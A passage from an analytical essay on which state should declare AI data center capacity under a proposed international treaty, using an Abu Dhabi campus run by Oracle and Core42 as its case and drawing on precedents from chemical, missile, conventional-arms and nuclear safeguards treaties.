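Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the three just described, and counted seven that contain a registry of chip locations. The eighth, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, also has chip registries, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The proposals differ much more on the threshold for regulation. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would regulate computing capacity from 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* from 10¹⁸. At 16-bit precision, these are roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

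Both proposals also set an upper limit, 10¹⁹ for Miotti and colleagues and 10²⁰ for Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten class capacity above these limits as prohibited. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would provide about 2.3 × 10²⁰. If counted as a single facility, it would be illegal under either proposal, and who declares it would not matter. Under Aguirre's limit, its legality would depend largely on how the site is divided, because each of the two buildings provides only slightly more than 10²⁰ and a single hall could provide much less.

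### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a declaration duty of its own. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports were to give each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order covered machines that were in a single data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

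Machines had to meet all of these conditions to count as a cluster. Oracle's hall and Core42's hall in the invented building would not have counted as one cluster, because no cable joins them. This definition suits a building with several tenants better than the draft treaty's does. It is worse at catching evasion, because an operator could escape it by spreading chips over several buildings. Scher and Thiergart also thought the threshold was too high for tracking chips effectively.

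In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule, never finalized, that would have applied the duty to American citizens, residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches. This is close to a home-state rule. It could have covered a cluster that Oracle ran in Abu Dhabi through a branch, but perhaps not one run by a separate Emirati subsidiary.

| Scheme | What the declaration covers | Threshold | Who reports |
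|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, and large training runs | 16 H100-equivalents; 10²² operations for a run | The state with jurisdiction |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, with their owners and locations | Left open | Chip owners or data center operators |
| Baker and colleagues | Uses of chips | Thousands of chips for several months | The party under verification |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Clusters and their total computing power | 10²⁰ operations per second | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster |

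### "Within their jurisdiction"

Scher and colleagues define twenty terms at the start of their draft, but not "jurisdiction". States generally have jurisdiction over their territory, and in many matters they also claim it over their companies abroad. An Oracle hall in Abu Dhabi could therefore fall under both US and Emirati jurisdiction. The paragraph on the register is no clearer, since it requires each state to list "their" clusters.

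Parts of the text suggest that these duties fall on the host state. The appendix on finding chips requires each country to locate all the clusters "within its borders" and companies to tell "domestic authorities" what they have. The country where a site stands must also give access for surprise inspections. But the first article requires states to prevent superintelligence within their "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction can extend beyond borders, since the second word would otherwise be redundant.

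The paper discusses cross-border work in connection with banned research. It gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third, and proposes that each state be responsible for its part. OpenAI staff in San Francisco who use machines in Abu Dhabi are in a similar position. However, the passage applies only to research, and the chip register has no equivalent provision.

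The rule on international transfers requires both the sending and the receiving state to work with the Technical Body. If a manufacturer ships Oracle's servers directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, the sender is Taiwan, for which the proposal suggests a special arrangement, and the receiver is the UAE. The United States has no role in that transfer. The proposal also lists possible ways to check what chips are doing, one of which is for the operator to declare its workloads. Oracle might then have to make such a declaration, but the proposal does not specify whether it would go through the US or the UAE government.

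All of this assumes that both the United States and the UAE join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a treaty between China and the members of NATO, with some AI-capable states still outside. The UAE is not a NATO member and could be one of them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would normally bar new chip deliveries to a country outside the treaty. American companies would still be running the chips already in Abu Dhabi, and the draft has no rule on whether the United States would have to register those chips.

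## How did earlier treaties treat foreign-run sites on a host's soil?

Earlier arms control treaties had to deal with one state's equipment on another state's soil. One of them also covers the case that the draft AI treaty leaves open, where the host has not joined the treaty. During the Cold War, American missiles were kept at British air bases and American tanks at German barracks. Today a European company enriches uranium in New Mexico. For each kind of site, negotiators had to decide which government would report what was there and which would let the inspectors in. Their answers differed, largely because a foreign army ran some of the sites and a company ran others.

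### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives the declarations and sends the inspectors. The OPCW's *Article III* requires a state to declare, within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, any chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" and any "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". The ownership test has no geographical limit, so a state must declare chemical shells it owns even if they are in a depot abroad.

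The host must also report weapons on its territory that another state owns and keeps in a place under foreign jurisdiction or control, such as a leased base. Suppose that states A and B are both members, and A keeps 500 gas shells on a base it controls in B. A declares the shells as their owner. B reports them under a separate heading, and Article III leaves them out of B's own inventory. Anyone who reads both declarations can see that there are 500 shells, not 1,000. If A leaves the shells out of its declaration, B's report exposes the omission. If A is not a member, B's report is the only one the OPCW gets.

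B may have no way to count shells on another state's base, but its report must still contain the same detail as an ordinary declaration, including the chemicals, the number of munitions and a map of the site. The rules are in the convention's Verification Annex. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an American nonprofit, keeps a copy titled *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. B is responsible for making arrangements with A "to ensure that the declarations are made", and must give its reasons if it can't. This obligation is weak, since B could meet it by writing that A had refused to cooperate, though that would put the refusal on record.

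Article III has two other rules under which two states report the same thing. A state that has transferred or received chemical weapons since 1946 must declare it, so a single shipment should appear in both the supplier's declaration and the recipient's. For transfers of more than one tonne of a chemical in a year, the annex requires the countries involved, the dates and, as precisely as possible, the present location. Under the other rule, both the state where abandoned chemical weapons lie and the state that left them there must declare them. Japan's wartime chemical weapons in China are the best-known case.

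#### Inspections on a host's territory

The annex defines a "Host State" as one on whose territory lie "facilities or areas of another State" that are subject to inspection. The "inspected State Party" is then the state that the facility belongs to. The definition of an inspected state is loosely drafted, because an inspection of a foreign base also takes place on the host's territory, which by itself would make the host an inspected state too. Elsewhere, however, the annex treats the two as different. The inspected state has the rights and obligations that come with the inspection, while the host must "facilitate" it and give the team the support it needs.

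In practice the OPCW notifies both governments at the same time. Inspectors must be able to enter the country at once and must get help to reach the site within 12 hours of arrival. Either government can reject individual inspectors beforehand, but neither can have someone removed from a team after receiving notice of the inspection. The inspected state receives the final report, but the annex has no separate provision for giving the host a copy, so a host that wanted to know the findings would have to ask the other government.

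The rules change if one of the two states is outside the convention. A member with a facility on a non-member's soil must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, which includes persuading the host to accept them. If a non-member controls a place on a member's soil, the member takes on the normal duties of both the host and the inspected state. In both cases, a member that fails to secure access must show that it tried. Negotiators could hardly have demanded more, because no state can promise access on behalf of a government that hasn't joined. The duty to declare does not change, so a member must still declare weapons it owns on a non-member's territory.

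These rules are a limited model for AI. Under the OPCW's *Article IV*, a host must make "the fullest efforts" to have another state's weapons removed within a year. The drafters planned for foreign stockpiles that would soon be gone, but a data center is meant to stay and take in new equipment every few years.

#### Chemical factories

A data center has more in common with a chemical factory than with a weapons depot, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has different rules for factories (Articles VI and VII, in the copy kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University). Each year, a state must declare the relevant chemicals and the facilities that handle them. It must also open to inspection any that are "located on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction ...". The owner's nationality doesn't matter. If a German company runs a plant in Texas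 that makes a listed chemical, the United States declares the plant and arranges the inspection, and Germany reports nothing.

The chemical convention uses the word "place," which avoids the draft AI treaty's ambiguity about jurisdiction. The convention ties jurisdiction to a location, and it is usually clear which state a location belongs to.

The home state has a smaller role. Each member must forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention bans. Abroad, its criminal law has to cover only "natural persons, possessing its nationality", meaning individual citizens. Germany must therefore be able to prosecute a German chemist who makes nerve gas in Texas, but it has no duty to police a German company's Texan subsidiary.

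### American missiles in Europe

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987, and agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States had missiles or supporting equipment in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, and the Soviet Union had some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. None of these seven "basing countries" joined the treaty.

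The duty to declare missiles fell on the country that possessed them. According to the treaty text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of all the missiles, launchers and support equipment "possessed by the Parties" as of November 1, 1987. They updated the lists every six months and reported each missile move within 48 hours of its completion. Britain did not have to declare the American missiles on its soil.

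Inspections were harder to arrange, because the United States had no power to promise that Soviet officers could enter Britain. The five Western host countries formally consented to the inspections, which provided "the legal basis" for the American promise to Moscow, according to Secretary of State George Shultz's report in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988).

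They gave it in a separate agreement with the United States three days after the treaty, on December 11, 1987. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991). The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for American facilities in the five countries. The hosts took on only the duties that the agreement spelled out, most of which were about speed:

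- Each host issued visas within 25 days of receiving the list of Soviet inspectors, so that they were ready before any inspection.
- When the Soviet Union announced an inspection, the United States told the host immediately, and the host had 90 minutes from notice of the flight plan to approve the flight.
- The team landed at an agreed airport, which in Britain was the air base at Greenham Common.
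- The United States named the site to the host at least an hour before the team set out for it.
- The host then had to clear the way so that the team arrived within nine hours of the Soviet side naming the site.

The hosts kept some control. They could object to an inspector who had committed a crime on their territory or whom they had expelled, and the United States then had to use its own treaty right to bar that person. They could also examine the team's equipment together with the Americans, choose the route to the site and nominate escorts. In effect, the hosts gave up the power to delay an inspection in return for a US promise not to accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them unless they expressly agreed.

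Each of the five hosts also exchanged letters with Moscow directly. In the British letters of December 21, 1987, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1991), Britain granted the Soviet Union inspection rights in return for a formal promise to follow the inspection rules strictly. The two governments added that this did not affect the "exclusive obligations" of the superpowers to each other. If British officials had blocked a Soviet team without good reason, Moscow could have complained to London under the letters and to Washington under the treaty. In June 1988, the British government told Parliament that it would escort Soviet inspectors "throughout their stay" at Greenham Common and Molesworth, according to Hansard (1988), the parliamentary record.

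West Germany's Pershing IA missiles didn't fit the scheme, because West Germany owned the missiles and the United States held their nuclear warheads. The treaty banned the American version of the same missile. In the last months of the talks, the Soviet Union insisted that the treaty include the German missiles' warheads, while the United States insisted that it could not cover a third country's systems. According to Shultz, the West German government settled the matter by announcing that it would dismantle its missiles after the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The United States would then take the warheads' reentry vehicles home and destroy them. The announcement was not legally binding. The treaty's rule, which was based on possession, left out the German missiles and was poorly suited to a weapon with two owners.

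The bases partly resemble a data center with a foreign tenant. Greenham Common, for example, was formally a Royal Air Force station operated by the US Air Force. The US government could order a base commander to open a hangar, but to direct Oracle it would need a law, a license condition or a contract. An Emirati subsidiary of Oracle would also have to obey Emirati law. The INF arrangements are therefore a better model for getting inspectors through a host's airport than for deciding who declares a company's equipment.

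### Tanks on shared bases

In 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited the battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and combat helicopters that each side could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993). Many of these weapons belonged to armies stationed in other countries. Unlike the INF hosts, those host countries had joined the treaty, so the rules for hosts could go into the main text.

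Each state reported its own equipment, including what it kept in other countries within the treaty area. The United States reported its tanks in Germany, and they counted toward American holdings. FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* calls the army's home country the "stationing State Party" and the receiving country the "host State Party". If a site held only the stationing state's weapons, that state was the inspected state there. If a site held weapons of two or more states, each was the inspected state for "its own conventional armaments and equipment". The team escorting inspectors around a stationing state's weapons normally included people from both the host and the stationing state.

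Inspectors chose a particular unit, which the treaty calls an object of verification, rather than a whole site. Suppose a base held a German tank battalion, an American artillery battalion and a repair workshop that both used. Inspectors who chose the American battalion could enter its areas and the shared workshop. To enter areas that the site diagram marked as belonging only to the German battalion, they had to choose that battalion as well, which used up another inspection. American guns that crossed into the German area during the visit could therefore escape the count unless the inspectors made that second choice.

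#### Two quotas

The treaty also limited how many inspections each state had to accept. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes two "passive" quotas, which cover inspections a state receives rather than carries out. Each state's quota for declared sites was based on the units it owned, including those in other countries. After the treaty's reductions were complete, a state had to accept inspections of 15 percent of its units each year. A state with 60 units at home and 40 abroad would have had to accept 15 inspections a year, which inspectors could use at either set of bases. An inspection of an American unit in Germany counted against the American quota, not the German one.

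Challenge inspections, which looked for undeclared weapons outside the declared sites, counted against a separate quota belonging to the state whose territory the inspectors wanted to search. This makes sense because the American army could open its own base in Germany, but only Germany could let inspectors into the forest or warehouse next door. Even a treaty that makes the operator's home state responsible for declared sites will need the host to allow searches for undeclared ones.

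#### The revision of 1999

In 1999 the members signed a revised version of the treaty. The text published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) allowed one state's weapons on another's territory only in conformity with international law, the host's "explicit consent" or a relevant resolution of the UN Security Council. The host had to give consent in advance, and it had to remain in effect.

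The revision also set a national ceiling on the weapons a state owned anywhere in the treaty area, and a territorial ceiling on the ground weapons on a state's soil, whoever owned them. An American tank in Germany would have counted toward the American national ceiling and the German territorial one. Counting it twice would have done no harm, because nobody would have added the two totals together. The revision never took effect. Russia left the original treaty in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it.

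The CFE Treaty is the best of these precedents for a site with several tenants, because its inspection rules allowed for two states' equipment standing side by side. But a tank normally has a single owner, whose soldiers drive it, while the chips in a data center hall can belong to one company and be used by another. The phrase "its own equipment" would therefore be much less clear when applied to chips.

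### A European uranium plant in New Mexico

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian uranium and plutonium do not go into weapons. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. The United States has nuclear weapons and had no such duty, but it volunteered its civilian plants. According to FAS's copy of the US–IAEA agreement, the agency may apply safeguards to nuclear material "in all facilities within the United States", except those with direct national security significance. Coverage therefore depends on a facility's location, as it does under the chemical factory rules.

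Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power plants, has British, Dutch and German owners, including the British and Dutch governments. Its plant in Eunice, New Mexico, is the only commercial enrichment capacity in the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*, and is operated by Louisiana Energy Services (Urenco, 2020). Enrichment is among the most sensitive civilian technologies because the same machines can make material for a bomb. Yet the plant falls under the American agreement, and nothing in the provision requires Britain, the Netherlands or Germany to declare it on the basis of ownership by its government or nationals.

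The US government can keep its promise to the IAEA because commercial nuclear plants need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to a 2026 NRC statement, the commission's rules require selected licensees to admit IAEA inspectors, follow written accounting procedures and report certain events immediately. A company that refused would be breaking American rules, wherever its shareholders lived. The missile bases did not need such rules to bind their operator, which already took orders from the government that had signed the treaty.

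The American case is weaker than the usual one in other respects. The government draws up a list of eligible sites, the IAEA chooses from it, and Washington can remove a site at any time. More than 250 NRC-licensed facilities have been on the list, according to the NRC, but only four currently submit accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors have visited just twelve since 1980. The American system is therefore poor evidence that declared facilities will be inspected, though Urenco's plant is still good evidence about who must declare a foreign-owned one.

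#### Obligated uranium

Foreign governments have a further claim on uranium in American plants, based on where the material or equipment came from. When Australia sells uranium to an American power company, an agreement between the two governments sets conditions that continue to apply after delivery. Material under such conditions is called "obligated", according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The US Department of Energy lists the conditions as safeguards, physical protection, a ban on use in explosives, and consent rights, which let the supplier approve or refuse certain later steps. About 24 such agreements were in force in 2003, according to the Federal Register (2003).

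The United States tracks these obligations in the same national database that records who holds nuclear material. Suppose a plant holds 100 tonnes of uranium, of which 30 carry an Australian obligation, 50 a Canadian one and 20 none. The American government can tell Australia that 30 tonnes fall under their agreement, and Canada that 50 do. These figures are labels on parts of the 100-tonne total, so Australia has not made a competing declaration of the plant and no one counts the 30 tonnes twice.

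A batch of nuclear material can carry several foreign obligations. NRC's *Foreign Obligation Codes* has separate codes for combinations, the longest of which covers Australia, Canada, Japan, the European nuclear community Euratom and "LES Centrifuge Enrichment". LES is Louisiana Energy Services, so uranium can acquire an obligation by being enriched in Urenco's centrifuges in New Mexico, apparently because the centrifuges came from Europe. *Obligations Accounting* (Hembree, 2016) defines foreign obligations as assurances about "material or equipment" transferred under a cooperation agreement. A supplier of machines can thus keep a claim on their output without declaring the plant.

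Because one kilogram of uranium is interchangeable with another of the same type, a company may also swap the obligation labels on two batches without moving either, if the US government approves beforehand. The NRC (2022) asks for the date, the quantities, the type and form of the material, the obligations involved and the purpose. The labels matter because uranium with a peaceful-use obligation cannot be used to maintain American nuclear weapons, and the stock of unobligated low-enriched uranium is shrinking.

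Some American facilities have carried negative obligation balances, meaning that their records showed them transferring more uranium with a certain label than they had. GAO reported that by June 2019 the responsible agency had set up a new report to monitor each facility's balance and was writing a handbook. According to *Management of Foreign Obligated Nuclear Material in the United States*, the underlying problem is that no single government guide sets out what facilities must report about obligated material, and facilities find the scattered rules hard to manage. Keeping a second set of records is therefore a real burden, even for an industry that has weighed and recorded its material for decades.

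In AI, computing time is a closer parallel to uranium than chips are, because an hour of computing on one chip is about as good as an hour on another of the same type, much as one kilogram of uranium is about as good as another. A chip can have a serial number, so a government could track the chip itself and would not need to swap labels.

### Armies and companies

Under the INF and CFE treaties, when a foreign army operated a site, its home state declared the equipment and answered for it at inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for weapons, but also requires a report from the host. For chemical factories and uranium plants, which are normally run by companies, the state where the plant stands makes the declaration and answers for the plant at inspections. I expect this has more to do with enforcement than principle.

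A host can search a company, fine it, and refuse or withdraw the license it needs to operate, but it cannot search a foreign army's barracks or fine the army's commander.

On this pattern, a commercial data center belongs in the host's declaration. Urenco's plant falls under the host's agreement even though centrifuge designs are closely guarded. Just as the host can report tonnes of uranium without learning how a centrifuge works, it could report a number of chips without learning how a model works. This precedent helps answer the secrecy objection, which also applies to the draft AI treaty's training reports. It is much weaker for a declaration of training code, which would contain the secret itself.

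| Treaty | Who declares | Who answers to inspectors | Likeness to a commercial data center | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons: the owner, with a separate report by the host. Factories: the state where they stand | Weapons: the state whose facility it is, with the host's help. Factories: the state where they stand | Low for weapons, high for factories | Two states can report the same items if each report is labeled |
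| INF Treaty | The superpower that possessed the missiles | The same superpower; the host had to admit inspectors quickly | Low: the operator was an air force | The host's consent has to be in writing before the first inspection |
| CFE Treaty | The state that owned the weapons | Each owner for its own weapons; the host for undeclared areas | Medium: several tenants, but all of them armies | Inspectors can check one tenant at a time on a shared site |
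| Nuclear safeguards | The state where the plant stands | The same state, through the company's license | High: a foreign-owned company on the host's soil | The host declares the total, and suppliers track their claims in separate books |

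## Which state would declare which capacity?

The United States and the UAE could both claim jurisdiction over an Oracle hall in Abu Dhabi. Before choosing which of them declares it, a treaty's drafters need to know the basis of each claim and what each government can find out about the hall.

### Three grounds for a claim

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law recognizes both territory and nationality as grounds for jurisdiction. The UAE can claim jurisdiction over the whole campus because it is on Emirati territory, and the United States can claim jurisdiction over the halls that American companies run.

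A company's nationality can depend on which legal test is used. International law usually treats a company as belonging to the state where it is incorporated, so an Oracle subsidiary incorporated in the UAE would count as Emirati. Some American rules instead classify a subsidiary by its parent. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that one of its license requirements for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the subsidiaries operate. If a treaty used the same test, Oracle's Emirati subsidiary would count as American.

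The third ground is actual control, the practical ability to decide what happens in the hall. Richardson and colleagues warn that a legal claim doesn't guarantee it. Control also depends on a government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states. At the campus, the UAE could order Khazna to cut the power to Oracle's machines, and the United States could order Oracle to lock every customer out of them. Either government could therefore stop the hall, but neither could easily keep it running against the other's wishes. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes the campus as "operated in partnership with several US companies", which doesn't help much in deciding who controls it. Actual control is therefore not a basis for choosing one state to make the declaration, though it is more useful for deciding who should answer for a false one.

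### Location and nationality give different maps

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels of sovereignty: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They applied these levels to nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and found that whether a country counts as sovereign depends on the level.

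The providers had 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of these, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American-run regions were therefore outside the United States, and non-European companies ran at least 21 of the 27 in the EU. If sovereignty requires both local territory and a domestic provider, only the United States, China and a few European countries have it.

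Neither Oracle nor Core42 was among the nine providers, so the census would have missed Stargate UAE. In an earlier census, from October 2023, the same three researchers covered six providers and found three cloud regions in the UAE, none of which offered the Nvidia AI chips they looked for. The UAE's share of world computing has changed considerably since then.

Richardson and colleagues studied a broader sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States, with data through the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment value. The researchers combined this share with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. American jurisdiction could then reach about 76 percent of world capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

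The United States would declare about 54 percent of the world's computing capacity if host states made the declarations, and up to about 76 percent if operators' home states did. These figures are rough because they use investment as a stand-in for capacity, and 36 percent of the investment value has no identified operator. A home-state rule would also remove foreign-run sites in the United States, such as Core42's, from the American total.

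### An invented ledger

The following ledger is invented so that we can apply each rule to the same facts. It describes 1 gigawatt of capacity in ten halls of 100 megawatts, all in Khazna buildings. Oracle runs eight halls and Core42 runs two. The ledger assumes that G42 owns the chips in two of Oracle's halls, which is consistent with the public evidence but not established by it.

| Halls | Operator | Chip owner | Power | Chips |
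|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Oracle | Oracle | 600 MW | 300,000 |
| 7–8 | Oracle | G42 | 200 MW | 100,000 |
| 9–10 | Core42 | G42 | 200 MW | 100,000 |

The chip numbers use Heim's figure of 2 kilowatts per B200 chip. The ledger assumes each hall's power use is known, which may not be true where halls share cooling.

Four rules are worth trying. With both states in the treaty and every report honest, they give these results:

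| Rule | UAE files | US files | Missed or counted twice | Who can check the facts | Who answers for a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host declares everything | 1,000 MW | 0 | Nothing | UAE, through entry and power records | UAE |
| Operator's home state declares | 200 MW | 800 MW | Nothing, if "operator" has one meaning | US, through Oracle's records; UAE for Core42 | US for halls 1–8, UAE for 9–10 |
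| Each state declares its own companies' halls | 200 or 400 MW | 800 or 600 MW | Up to 200 MW either way | Each state, for its own list only | Each for its own list; nobody for a gap |
| Both declare and the reports are matched | 1,000 MW | 800 MW | Nothing, if nobody adds the two figures | Both, from different records | Each for its own report |

### The host declares everything

The UAE reports 1,000 megawatts and the United States reports none. Each hall is declared once, whoever owns the chips. If a French company rented hall 8, the UAE would still declare it, whether or not France had joined the treaty.

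The host also has the best means of enforcement. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states can more easily impose rules on computing hardware in their own territory, because laws that reach abroad are hard to enforce and other states may contest them. Emirati officials can enter a Khazna building without US permission. If Oracle refused to give a chip count, the UAE could fine its local subsidiary or have Khazna disconnect the hall. The host state already makes the declarations for the chemical plants and the New Mexico uranium plant, so negotiators would have precedents to follow.

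The UAE would still depend on Oracle to know what is inside the racks. If Oracle reported 40,000 chips in a hall that holds 50,000, the missing 10,000 would draw about 20 megawatts, a fifth of the hall's power supply, and Khazna ought to notice. If Oracle left out only 500 chips, they would draw 1 megawatt, which Khazna could easily mistake for extra cooling on a hot day. The UAE would then be responsible for a false declaration it had made in good faith.

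Other countries worried about American AI might object that 800 megawatts of American-run computing would count toward the Emirati total and not the American one. The UAE could fix this by naming the operator of each hall, but Scher and colleagues do not require that in their register.

### The operator's home state declares

Under this rule, the United States reports 800 megawatts and the UAE 200. The argument for it is that the US government can compel the parent company. Oracle must know what machines it has in Abu Dhabi to run them, and an American regulator can demand that list from head office, with penalties that would hurt Oracle far more than an Emirati fine on a subsidiary. There is precedent in US and Chinese laws that, as Richardson and colleagues point out, make each country's companies hand over data to the government even when it is stored abroad.

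But the United States can't check the list against the machines without Emirati permission. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it did over data access after the CLOUD Act, the American law on data held abroad. An American official who wanted to count racks in hall 3 would need a visa and Khazna's permission to enter.

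The rule also fails when an operator comes from a country outside the treaty. If such a company took over hall 8, the United States would report 700 megawatts, the UAE would still report 200, and no state would report the remaining 100, even if everyone were honest.

A treaty would also need a narrower definition of "operator" than the one Richardson and colleagues used, such as the company that controls who may use the computers. They counted a company as an operator if it either ran the data center or provided cloud services there. That is reasonable for a survey, but at this site both Khazna and Oracle would qualify. The UAE could then declare ten halls and the United States eight, for a total of 1,800 megawatts on a site that has 1,000.

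Even with a good definition, if G42's home state changed from the UAE to the United States, the capacity declared by the United States would rise from 800 to 1,000 megawatts and the UAE's would fall to zero.

### Each state declares its own companies' halls

Under this rule, each government decides which halls belong to its companies and files its list without seeing the other's. The rule resembles the previous one but has no common test for assigning a hall.

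The reason to want separate filing is commercial secrecy. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, none would or could say how many AI chips the providers had in each region. The companies treat those numbers as highly confidential. Oracle has particular reason to be cautious in Abu Dhabi because Core42, which has close ties to the Emirati government, also sells computing. With separate filing, Oracle's inventory would go to Washington and the treaty body without passing through an Emirati ministry.

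The protection would be uneven under Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The United States would see Core42's figures and China would see Oracle's, but the UAE would see none of Oracle's.

Halls 7 and 8 expose the bigger flaw. Oracle runs them and G42 owns the chips, so either government could honestly include or omit them. The combined total depends on which test each government happens to use:

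| | UAE files by operator: 200 MW | UAE files by chip owner: 400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| **US files by operator: 800 MW** | 1,000 MW, correct | 1,200 MW, halls 7 and 8 counted twice |
| **US files by chip owner: 600 MW** | 800 MW, halls 7 and 8 missing | 1,000 MW, correct |

Nobody has lied in any of the four cases, but when the halls are missing from the declarations, the treaty's accounts omit 100,000 chips. The treaty body could prevent this by imposing a single test, though that would be the home-state rule again with sealed envelopes added.

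### Both declare and the reports are matched

The UAE would report all ten halls, and the United States would report the eight that Oracle runs. The treaty body would compare the two lists hall by hall and take the site total, 1,000 megawatts, from the Emirati list. Adding the two lists together would count Oracle's halls twice and give 1,800 megawatts. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar method for weapons on foreign bases.

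Only this rule gives the treaty body a second figure to compare. If the UAE omits hall 5, the American report reveals it. If Oracle understates the chips in hall 5, the Emirati report may show more machines or more power than the American chip count would require.

But two reports on the same hall may not be comparable. Suppose the UAE reports "Building 5, 100 MW" as of January 1, and the United States reports "Oracle Abu Dhabi East, 46,000 chips" as of March 31. These might be the same hall, and both figures might be right. If both reports gave a shared hall number, used the same date and counted chips, they might show 50,000 chips for the UAE and 46,000 for the United States, and someone could look for the other 4,000. Those chips may be in crates that Khazna has admitted to the site but Oracle hasn't yet entered in its inventory.

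The reports must also come from different records. If both governments get their figures from Oracle, their reports will match even if Oracle's figures are wrong. If each government has a 5 percent chance of overlooking a given hall and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 0.25 percent. If both rely on the same list, the chance is still 5 percent. The Emirati report should therefore rely on what Khazna and Emirati officials can see for themselves, such as deliveries, racks and power, while the American report should rely on Oracle's inventory.

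Matching the host state's reports against the home state's has two weaknesses that better paperwork won't fix. The first is that it doesn't cover halls 9 and 10, where the UAE is both host and home state, so 200 of the 1,000 megawatts have only one report. The third level in Hawkins and colleagues' scheme, the chip supplier's nationality, helps somewhat here. Nvidia is American, and its sales records would give the treaty body a rough check on Core42, although they show what was delivered, not what is there now. The second weakness is collusion. The two governments are partners in this project, and if they agreed to leave out the same hall, their reports would still match.

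### When only one of the two has joined

All of this assumes that both states are in the treaty. If only one is, the share of the campus's capacity that must be declared depends heavily on which rule the treaty uses.

| Rule | Only the US has joined | Only the UAE has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Host declares everything | 0 | 1,000 MW |
| Operator's home state declares | 800 MW | 200 MW |
| Each declares its own companies' halls (by operator) | 800 MW | 200 MW |
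| Both declare and the reports are matched | 800 MW, unmatched | 1,000 MW, unmatched |

The matched rule does as well as the best alternative in each column because neither state's duty depends on the other's. This is a stronger argument for the rule than the comparison, which doesn't work when one state is absent.

If the United States had joined the treaty and the UAE had not, Core42's two halls would go unreported under every rule, and inspectors would still need the UAE's consent to enter Oracle's. Scher and colleagues' draft would also reduce the site's capacity over time. Its presumption against chip deliveries to outsiders extends to "entities outside a Party State", which on a plain reading includes Oracle's own operation in Abu Dhabi, so the 400,000 chips already there would normally not be replaced.

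Remote location checks could partly make up for the lack of access. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that respond to signals from servers at known places, with the delay showing roughly how far away each chip is. The United States could use this to show that Oracle's chips were still in the Abu Dhabi area. The method probably needs new chips, or an extra processor beside each chip, with better protection than today's chips have, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

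The opposite case, in which the UAE joins and the United States does not, could not arise under Scher and colleagues' draft, because the United States is one of the two founding members of its governing council. Under some other treaty, the UAE could require Oracle to report as a condition of doing business, and the United States could order Oracle not to comply. If Oracle obeyed the American order, the UAE would have to base its report on power records and whatever equipment its officials could count inside the data centers. The UAE seems unlikely to join such a treaty over American objections, because the whole project depends on American chips.

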